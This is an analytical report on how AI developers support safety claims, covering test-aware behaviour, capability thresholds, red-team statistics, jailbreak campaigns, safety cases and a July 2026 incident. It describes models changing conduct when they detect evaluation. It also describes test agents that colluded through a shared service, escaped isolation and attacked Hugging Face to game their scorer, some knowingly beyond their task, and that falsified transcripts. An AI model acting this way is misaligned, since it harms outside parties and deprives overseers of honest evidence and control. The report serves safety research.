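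An experiment supports this explanation. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its score, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation moved the score a long way up or down. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. If they are right, though, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that it makes the model look better than it is.

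OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* in December 2026. According to Infobae's summary, each generation of models gets better at detecting tests, by noticing made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Recorded conversations with real users don't solve the problem, because someone still has to simulate the tools' replies.

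Anthropic's models show the same trend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company's two newest models, released in November, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), LessWrong user peralice added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the same line made almost no difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). The test used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

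Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Most of these measurements concern what a model chooses to do, while a capability threshold concerns what it is able to do. A model that cheats less when it sees the word "benchmark" has not hidden an ability. But the measurements do show that models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response, which is most of what sandbagging would require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' hidden abilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

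### Decisions since August 2026

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

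OpenAI first said it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, but within a month it treated the threshold as crossed. Anthropic had left the same question open for Claude Opus 4. Both companies released their models with extra safeguards, so they differed in what they told the public about the danger.

Anthropic continues to rule out its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and acknowledged some uncertainty. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users.) In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.2.

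The evidence for that conclusion came partly from teams of specialists who had 16 hours to write a research plan with the model's help. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. But no plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new its ideas were.

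These scores are reasonable grounds for thinking that the model falls short, and thezvi agrees with the decision. But he objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows which score would have led to a different one. A test can rule out a capability only if some possible result would have led to the conclusion that the model has it.

The most confusing sequence of events involved the AI-research threshold, which now concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reports based on unusually deep access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

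The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the figure as 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood relative to its own policy.

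Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, while the policy also covers what the company expects to happen. Anthropic based its announcement on the models it expected to build next.

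thezvi objects that the evidence didn't support the system card either. Anthropic's own estimate of the pace was 1.88 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated estimates came out at 2 or more. By the reasoning that the FDA applied to diabetes drugs, a company can rule out a doubling only if the upper end of its interval is below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, also thought that the company had already crossed the line. In Anthropic's defence, the estimate measures faster progress from every cause, and the threshold counts only the part that is due to AI. That part could be smaller than a doubling even if the total were slightly above one.

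### Does precaution answer the objection?

The case for precautionary safeguards is that a developer who can't show that a model is safe without them can add them, so the public doesn't bear the risk of an inconclusive test. Anthropic said that applying the level 3 protections early also let it improve them before it needed them.

The safeguards can also become less disruptive over time. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic claims that the protection is just as strong. A mistaken precaution blocks requests from honest biologists and programmers, but the developer can reduce the number of refusals or reverse the decision.

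The argument against taking precautions whenever a danger can't be ruled out is that the developer never has to say whether the danger is real. Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty gave it only "a weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act. If one company quietly adds classifiers and its competitors don't, people who want to misuse a model can use a competitor's. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is also a much stronger warning to everyone else than "we could not rule it out."

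Precaution also depends on having a practical safeguard to add. Anthropic had one for Claude Opus 4. A company facing spies from the most capable governments may not have one, by Anthropic's own account, and a company whose AI is speeding up its research can't deal with that by adding a filter. Without a practical safeguard, a company has to use whatever evidence it has to decide whether to continue.

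The objection is answered for the lower thresholds, where safeguards exist and a developer can assume the worst. For the higher ones, developers still make negative claims, and much of the weakness in those claims does not come from the logical difficulty of proving a negative. Developers could say before testing which result would change their decision, much as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers register their plans in advance. In November, Anthropic's result would have passed if it had committed to a best estimate below 2, since its estimate was 1.88, but failed if it had committed to an upper end below 2, since that figure was 2.28.

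## Red-team tests that find no failure

When Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 lacked a dangerous ability, it added safeguards. It then needed evidence for a different negative claim, that people could not get past them. Developers look for this evidence with red teams, people or programs that deliberately try to make a system fail before others do. In the simplest test, the red team sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it answers, so the best possible result is zero.

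In July 2026 Kaur calculated how much evidence of safety a red-team test provides when it finds no failures. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, so readers can check it. The paper is weaker on failure rates, which Kaur had to assume because developers have published few measurements of them.

### Telling two failure rates apart

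The zero-failure bound puts an upper limit on a single failure rate, while Kaur asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind about which of two rates is true. Suppose a developer claims that new safeguards have halved the share of harmful prompts its model answers, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The developer tests the model on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, and the model answers none.

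If the rate were still 0.1%, a clean run would have a 59% chance of happening. If it were 0.05%, the chance would be 77%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

((1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.0005))⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the clean run was equally likely at either failure rate and so was no evidence for one over the other. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. The same 520 prompts are much more useful for detecting more common failures.

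| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate (was 50%) | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 138 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1,386 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 13,862 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 138,629 |

In the first row, even one harmful answer would favor the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. For rates below about 0.13%, a single harmful answer gives the developer more information than a clean run would.

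If the developer only wants to avoid approving a model that fails 1% of the time or more, the zero-failure bound applies, and requiring 299 prompts with no failures keeps the chance of that mistake under 5%. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed have at least that many prompts. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets has only 2,100.

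Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With only the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

### Where larger tests stop helping

Kaur supposes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts for one kind of harm. If none of them produces a failure, the odds that the model has a given failure rate rather than half that rate fall by at least half only if the given rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging such tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

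The floor depends on the rates being compared and the number of prompts. It falls to about 0.7 in 100,000 if the developer compares the higher rate with zero, and it falls tenfold with a million prompts. A million automated prompts may be affordable, but somebody still has to judge the answers. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related harms are rarer than the floor, because nobody has good measurements of them.

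How much evidence a regulator should want depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose it thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the two failure rates equally likely. Kaur shows that it should then allow release only if the tests cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts with no failures if the higher rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

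### What the test counted

Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, which are not independent. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the usual correction is

520 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 153.

The 520 prompts then give about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

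Published results can also leave it unclear what the developer counted. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of harmful responses, which is what users would experience, could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials across nine public documents from frontier developers.

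The source of the prompts also matters. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows that the sets do not represent ordinary use, though they were not designed to. The comparison does not show how well they represent attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

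Similar doubts apply to the "attack success rate", the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, which developers use to compare models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when this rate measures a system's safety, and notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests. If one company reports 2% and another 5%, the difference may come from the attacks they chose or from how strictly they graded the answers.

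### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

All these calculations count a refusal as a pass, but some refusals are closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once might get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts or once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Anthropic, uses these probabilities to predict failures that its tests are too small to show.

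For each prompt, the researchers calculate the probability that the model will give a specific harmful answer. They use the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, so they don't have to wait for the answer to appear. They then look at the most dangerous prompts in the sample, because most of the risk usually comes from a few of them.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the highest probability of success among a set of prompts grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts would succeed once in 10⁸ attempts and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore succeed about once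 in 2,400 attempts, though nobody has tested more than 1,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the extremes, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time.

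This gets much more out of a clean test than counting refusals does. But the forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten and underestimates the danger a third of the time, so it needs a large safety margin. Outside testers also can't use the version of the method that takes less compute unless the developer shares the model's word probabilities. Most importantly, the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

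### Why attackers break the calculation

Suppose a model answers 1.4 in 100,000 harmful prompts of some kind. A test of 100,000 such prompts has a 25% chance of finding no failures. An attacker whose program sends a million of them would almost certainly succeed, and could expect about 14 harmful answers. The attacker doesn't need any skill, only more attempts than the tester made.

Skilled attackers need fewer attempts because they choose their prompts and learn from each refusal. They can also share what they find. If someone posts a prompt that works half the time and 10,000 people each use it once, the model gives about 5,000 harmful answers, even though its failure rate on the original test set has not changed.

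Kaur makes the more general point that a clean run on prompts from one source sets no limit on the failure rate for prompts from another, unless someone can show how the two sources are related. Prompts that cause failures might be almost absent from the test set but make up nearly everything attackers send. So a clean run of 520 prompts supports the claim that a model answers fewer than 0.6% of prompts like those in the set, but it is very little evidence that no prompt will get an answer.

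People who look for weaknesses in AI systems do find them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at an event run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the company Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The government never published the report, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses were.

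Red teams can search for failures too, and a search that finds none can be much stronger evidence than a list of prompts that produced none. Kaur's extension of the calculation counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because the team bases each prompt on the results of earlier ones. If a team would break 90% of poorly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones, failing to break a model cuts the odds that it is poorly protected by a factor of nine. In the comparison of failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

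If the team would also break 85% of the well-protected models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate against weak models therefore does not by itself make a red team's failure informative. Kaur's formula even implies that a team that can break 90% of both kinds learns nothing when it fails. But most people would reasonably take such a failure as a sign that the model was better protected than either kind, a possibility that a comparison of only two hypotheses leaves out.

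These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can estimate how often a red team breaks weak models by testing it on models with known weaknesses. Kaur reports that developers often have such models but almost never publish how the red team did against them. Estimating how often the team breaks well-protected models is harder, because it requires models already known to be well protected. Evaluation awareness adds another problem, since a model that recognizes the test may be harder to break during it than afterwards.

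### A proof about guardrails

In May 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. According to NIST's summary, it shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop an AI system from giving forbidden answers.

In the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. Vassilev first observes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding irrelevant words. For any large number n, only finitely many computer programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement "every program that can print this prompt is longer than n" is therefore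 true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could prove the statement for even one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then prints the prompt it applies to. This program would be short, because n appears in it only once and takes few digits to write. A short program would then print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove the statement for any prompt.

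Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this step is doubtful. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without deciding whether that statement is true. The proof even assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts. The conclusion also needs an assumption that legitimate requests get through, which the theorem doesn't include, because a filter that blocked every message would resist every attack.

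The conclusion is still plausible for useful chatbots. People can phrase a request in countless ways, and a filter strict enough to stop every harmful version would probably also stop many harmless requests. Practical experience is better evidence for this than the theorem.

Vassilev also assumes that the system contains information that attackers want. If a model never learned a dangerous fact and cannot work it out, no prompt will extract it. Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for that case.

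Neither theorem gives attackers a method or indicates how long a search would take. Similarly, anyone could in principle read a bank's encrypted messages by trying every possible key, but the search would take so long that banks rely on encryption anyway. Mathematicians can estimate how long that search would take, but nobody can calculate how long it takes to find a prompt that works, so testers have to measure it by trying.

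Vassilev told NIST that, in practice, defenders should aim for a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that they keep searching for successful prompts, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Resistance to a stated effort

Makers of safes have long made claims of this kind. An American testing laboratory rates some safes by how many minutes, such as 15 or 30, they withstand experts with specified tools. A shopkeeper can compare the rating with how quickly a guard would arrive, even though nobody claims that the safe is impossible to open. The NRC similarly defines which attackers the guards at nuclear plants must defeat.

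For an AI model, the claim would be that attackers with a stated level of skill and access spent a stated time looking for a way past the safeguards and did not find one. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single approach that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

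If people make such discoveries at a steady average rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as to prompts. After 3,000 hours without a discovery, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent a combined 3,700 more hours would find about three or four on average.

The prototype had refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and then gave the public a week to attack the new version. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak. The earlier test, which found no universal jailbreak, was of a different system, but the later discovery of one would not have been surprising even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

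Hours of testing are a crude measure, because an expert may achieve in one hour what a beginner could not in a hundred. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. For questions about biological misuse, finding one took the institute's specialists about 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. Two models can't establish a trend, but these times are much more informative than the fact that both models eventually failed.

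A failed attack shows only that defeating the safeguards takes more effort than that particular team put in, whereas a successful one sets an upper limit on the effort needed, at least for someone as skilled as the attacker.

An effort rating also means less for an AI model than for a safe. Every burglar has to spend the 30 minutes, but once somebody finds and shares a working prompt, the next attacker needs almost no time. The developer can block the prompt as soon as it finds out, so a complete claim would also state how quickly the developer detects and closes a weakness, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

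### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested the widely used chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes the tests. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about them.

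GAO investigators tested each of four chatbots once, randomly assigning two to a scenario involving a mass-casualty attack and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past the safeguards and had usable information from every chatbot in less than 12 hours. The GAO did not publish its prompts or methods, or which chatbot produced which result.

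The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and checked them with experts and site visits. They judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists some errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which there was no event.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few for statistical significance and did not allow comparisons between the chatbots. Even if the tests had been equivalent and independent, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 47%. But one success refutes the claim that a chatbot's safeguards would hold against these investigators for 12 hours. Anthropic did not defend such a claim and, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog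 gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content.

Anthropic instead questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The tests are therefore good evidence of how long the safeguards held, but weak evidence of how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already do.

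The companies also replied that they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the model generally refused more of them and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Even if confirmed, the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles new attacks, because the investigators had developed those requests against an older model. Somebody would have to search for new attacks to find out how long the newer safeguards would hold.

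## Safety cases and the unlisted failure of July 2026

A company deciding whether to release a model can consider capability tests, filters, security controls and staff who watch for misuse, as well as a red team's failure to break the model. Somebody has to judge whether these are enough together. A safety case sets out that judgement as an argument, so that other people can look for weak steps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

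### How the argument fits together

Arguing that a lift is "safe" requires saying what would count as unsafe. A safety case therefore starts with a top claim specific enough to be wrong, such as "this lift will not fall while carrying passengers". The scope states the conditions under which the claim holds, for example that the lift carries at most eight people and that an engineer inspects it every six months. Sub-claims support the top claim, such as that the cable can hold five times the full load and that the brakes will stop the lift if the cable breaks. Each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as a load test, and the argument explains why the sub-claims together are enough to establish the top claim.

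A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of these steps. For example, an identical lift may have fallen, which would contradict the top claim, or the gauge in the load test may have given false readings. Even if the readings were accurate, the engineers may have tested a new cable, while the one in the building is 20 years old. The author then answers the defeater, changes the lift or the claim, or records the doubt as open so that whoever approves the lift can take it into account.

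The scope is harder to write for AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they control, then usually argue only about intended use under stated conditions. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they fail to address some of the risks they are responsible for. Some users deliberately misuse chatbots, and AI agents work through other people's software, so Long doubts that the method transfers easily to advanced systems.

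Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for future models. It considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

### A short case for a frontier model

Suppose a company worries that its new model could help people make a particular toxin. The top claim of its safety case might be that, until 30 June, the model will not give material help in making this toxin to anyone using the company's chat service. The safety case defines material help as at least doubling a novice's chance of success compared with using the internet alone.

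The company could try to show that the model lacks the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that developers will argue this for weaker systems and will argue from safeguards for more dangerous ones. The trial of 153 novices could not rule out a doubling, so this company relies on safeguards. It lists the ways someone could get help and argues that each is closed.

| Route to material help | Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater and its status |
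|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks directly | The model refuses or a filter blocks the answer | 3,000 varied prompts without a failure | Real users may phrase requests differently. Partly answered by sampling real conversations |
| Somebody works around the filter | This takes experts over 100 hours, and staff close the gap within a day | Red-team results and response drills | Some attackers may be better than the red team. Partly answered by public rewards |
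| Somebody steals the model | Security controls stop criminals | An outside audit | A powerful government might succeed. Accepted, and excluded from the claim |
| Somebody retrains the model | The company does not offer retraining | The service's settings | A later product might offer it. Answered, because the case would then expire |

Each row can be examined and improved, but the step from the rows to the top claim assumes there is no fifth route. Suppose in March the company lets the model hand parts of a task to other copies of itself, and the filter reads only what the user sees. Somebody could then get help even though every sub-claim in the table is still true. The defeater "the list of routes may be incomplete" belongs in the case from the start, and the author cannot honestly mark it as answered.

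Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company puts the chance of material help before 30 June at 1% for each of the four listed routes, so that together they contribute at most 4%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance it missed a route, and that a missed route would lead to material help a third of the time. That adds 3.3%, for a total of about 7%. Making every listed route ten times safer lowers the total only to 3.7%, and proving every listed route perfectly safe would still leave 3.3%.

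The company can support its 1% figures with tests, but the 10% is a judgement about what it has failed to think of. Nuclear regulators call this completeness uncertainty. The best evidence for the 10% would be a record of how often earlier safety cases missed something, and AI companies have hardly begun to keep such a record.

### The danger of arguing for a chosen conclusion

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a bridge is safe will collect the tests it has passed, but she would look for rust if she had to show how it could fall. Leveson wanted engineers to use methods for finding ways a system could cause harm.

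A British accident supports her view. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that failed to deal with the likely cause, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The company had also left open about 40% of the hazards it listed, and listing a hazard doesn't protect passengers unless somebody has to act on it.

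Defenders of safety cases reply that people are inclined to think what they have built is safe, whatever paperwork the regulator requires, and that a written argument at least gives a sceptic something to attack. They have also changed the method to encourage attacks. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed measuring confidence by the doubts, or defeaters, that authors have raised and removed, so that a case with ten defeaters and nine good answers is stronger than one with no defeaters. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors are asked to keep searching for doubts until none that remain would change the decision.

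These changes reduce the bias but do not remove it, because the people searching for defeaters often work for the company that wants to sell the product. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators read a safety case alongside a "risk case", in which somebody else argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history does not show that a rival argument would be useless, and courts have long relied on opposing arguments.

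### What safety engineers think of the AI versions

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, have a larger complaint. AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in other industries, but that record is no evidence for AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries used.

In their view, the most important omission is everything that happens before release. A safety case for an aircraft engine begins with the design and continues until the engine is scrapped. Engineers trust the engine because of both its tests and the decisions they made throughout its development. The AI cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers could not find a problem with it. Some also have gaps in their reasoning. One bases the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" on test results, with no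 argument connecting the two.

AI developers do not design a model's behaviour part by part, so they cannot fully copy the aircraft engineers. But they choose its training data, its rewards and the computers it runs on, and they could justify each choice in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues published this criticism several months before the July incident, which happened during testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A safety case limited to the release of finished models would not have covered the incident.

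*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a hypothetical company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. It examines the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The analysis starts from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for one component and a review of that safety case.

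The work changed the design as well as the document. They withdrew an inherited justification for human oversight and raised three challenges to the claim that the company could shut the agent down in time. The agent might do harm between detection and response, it might become more capable while the claim was still in force, and its code might already be in robots that customers had bought.

Barrett and colleagues also ask the people writing a safety case to list its simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision. The person who approves the system must state what she does not understand and whether it matters. They treat a feeling of unease as a reason to look for another defeater. They judged that the method could be applied, but they tried it on only two scenarios, played the roles themselves, and did not administer the tests they devised for decision-makers. They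 report that AI developers do not currently provide the component safety cases that a customer like the robot company would need.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show what the models could do, and it relied on isolation to prevent harm.

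The setup relied on the assumptions that the agents could not reach the open internet, beyond the limited access some tasks needed, and that agents working on separate tasks could not cooperate. Both were false, because all the agents could use an internal service that supplied software, and they misused it to leave each other messages and to reach the open internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could trick it. Some noted that this was outside their task and carried on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)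 explains that OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

The assumptions had failed before. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security alert in late June led responders to the tests, but they advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. When the internal service broke down in early July, OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and restarted the tests. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the messages were. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

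Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A company would cite transcripts as evidence that its agents had behaved well. Barrett and colleagues had listed attacks on the evidence as a risk that safety cases need to consider.

METR acknowledges that its account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

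A smaller test might well have missed all this. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that a single agent started the main message board. Other agents then joined it, so the failures were not independent and the zero-failure bound would not have applied.

### Had anyone listed it?

OpenAI's published hazard lists came close to covering this failure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It put "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy" in a separate group of research topics, for which the company was still working out how harm might occur. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published about six weeks before the attack, covered some internal uses in which models might get around oversight. According to the technical report, uncontrolled network activity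 was among the risks the test's restrictions were meant to prevent.

Outside researchers had also listed part of the failure. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), named collusion between AI agents as one of three main ways groups of agents can fail.

These entries cover the broad hazards, but none describes hundreds of agents in separate tests finding each other, dividing up the work and attacking an outside company to learn how a test was scored. One of METR's investigators, who studies such risks professionally, admitted in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected it.

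The July failure was therefore closer to Fukushima, whose owner knew about tsunamis but planned for a much smaller one, than to an unimaginable event. A standard exercise in chemical plants, called a hazard and operability study, could have helped. Engineers take each thing the design is supposed to do and ask what would happen if it did not. Applied to "separate agents cannot communicate", the exercise would have led them to ask what would happen if the agents could, even if nobody foresaw how. But OpenAI would not have learned from it how bad the consequences could be. An analyst who thought of two agents sharing a file would have rated the hazard as minor, much as Boeing underrated the hazard of a false activation of MCAS.

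### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

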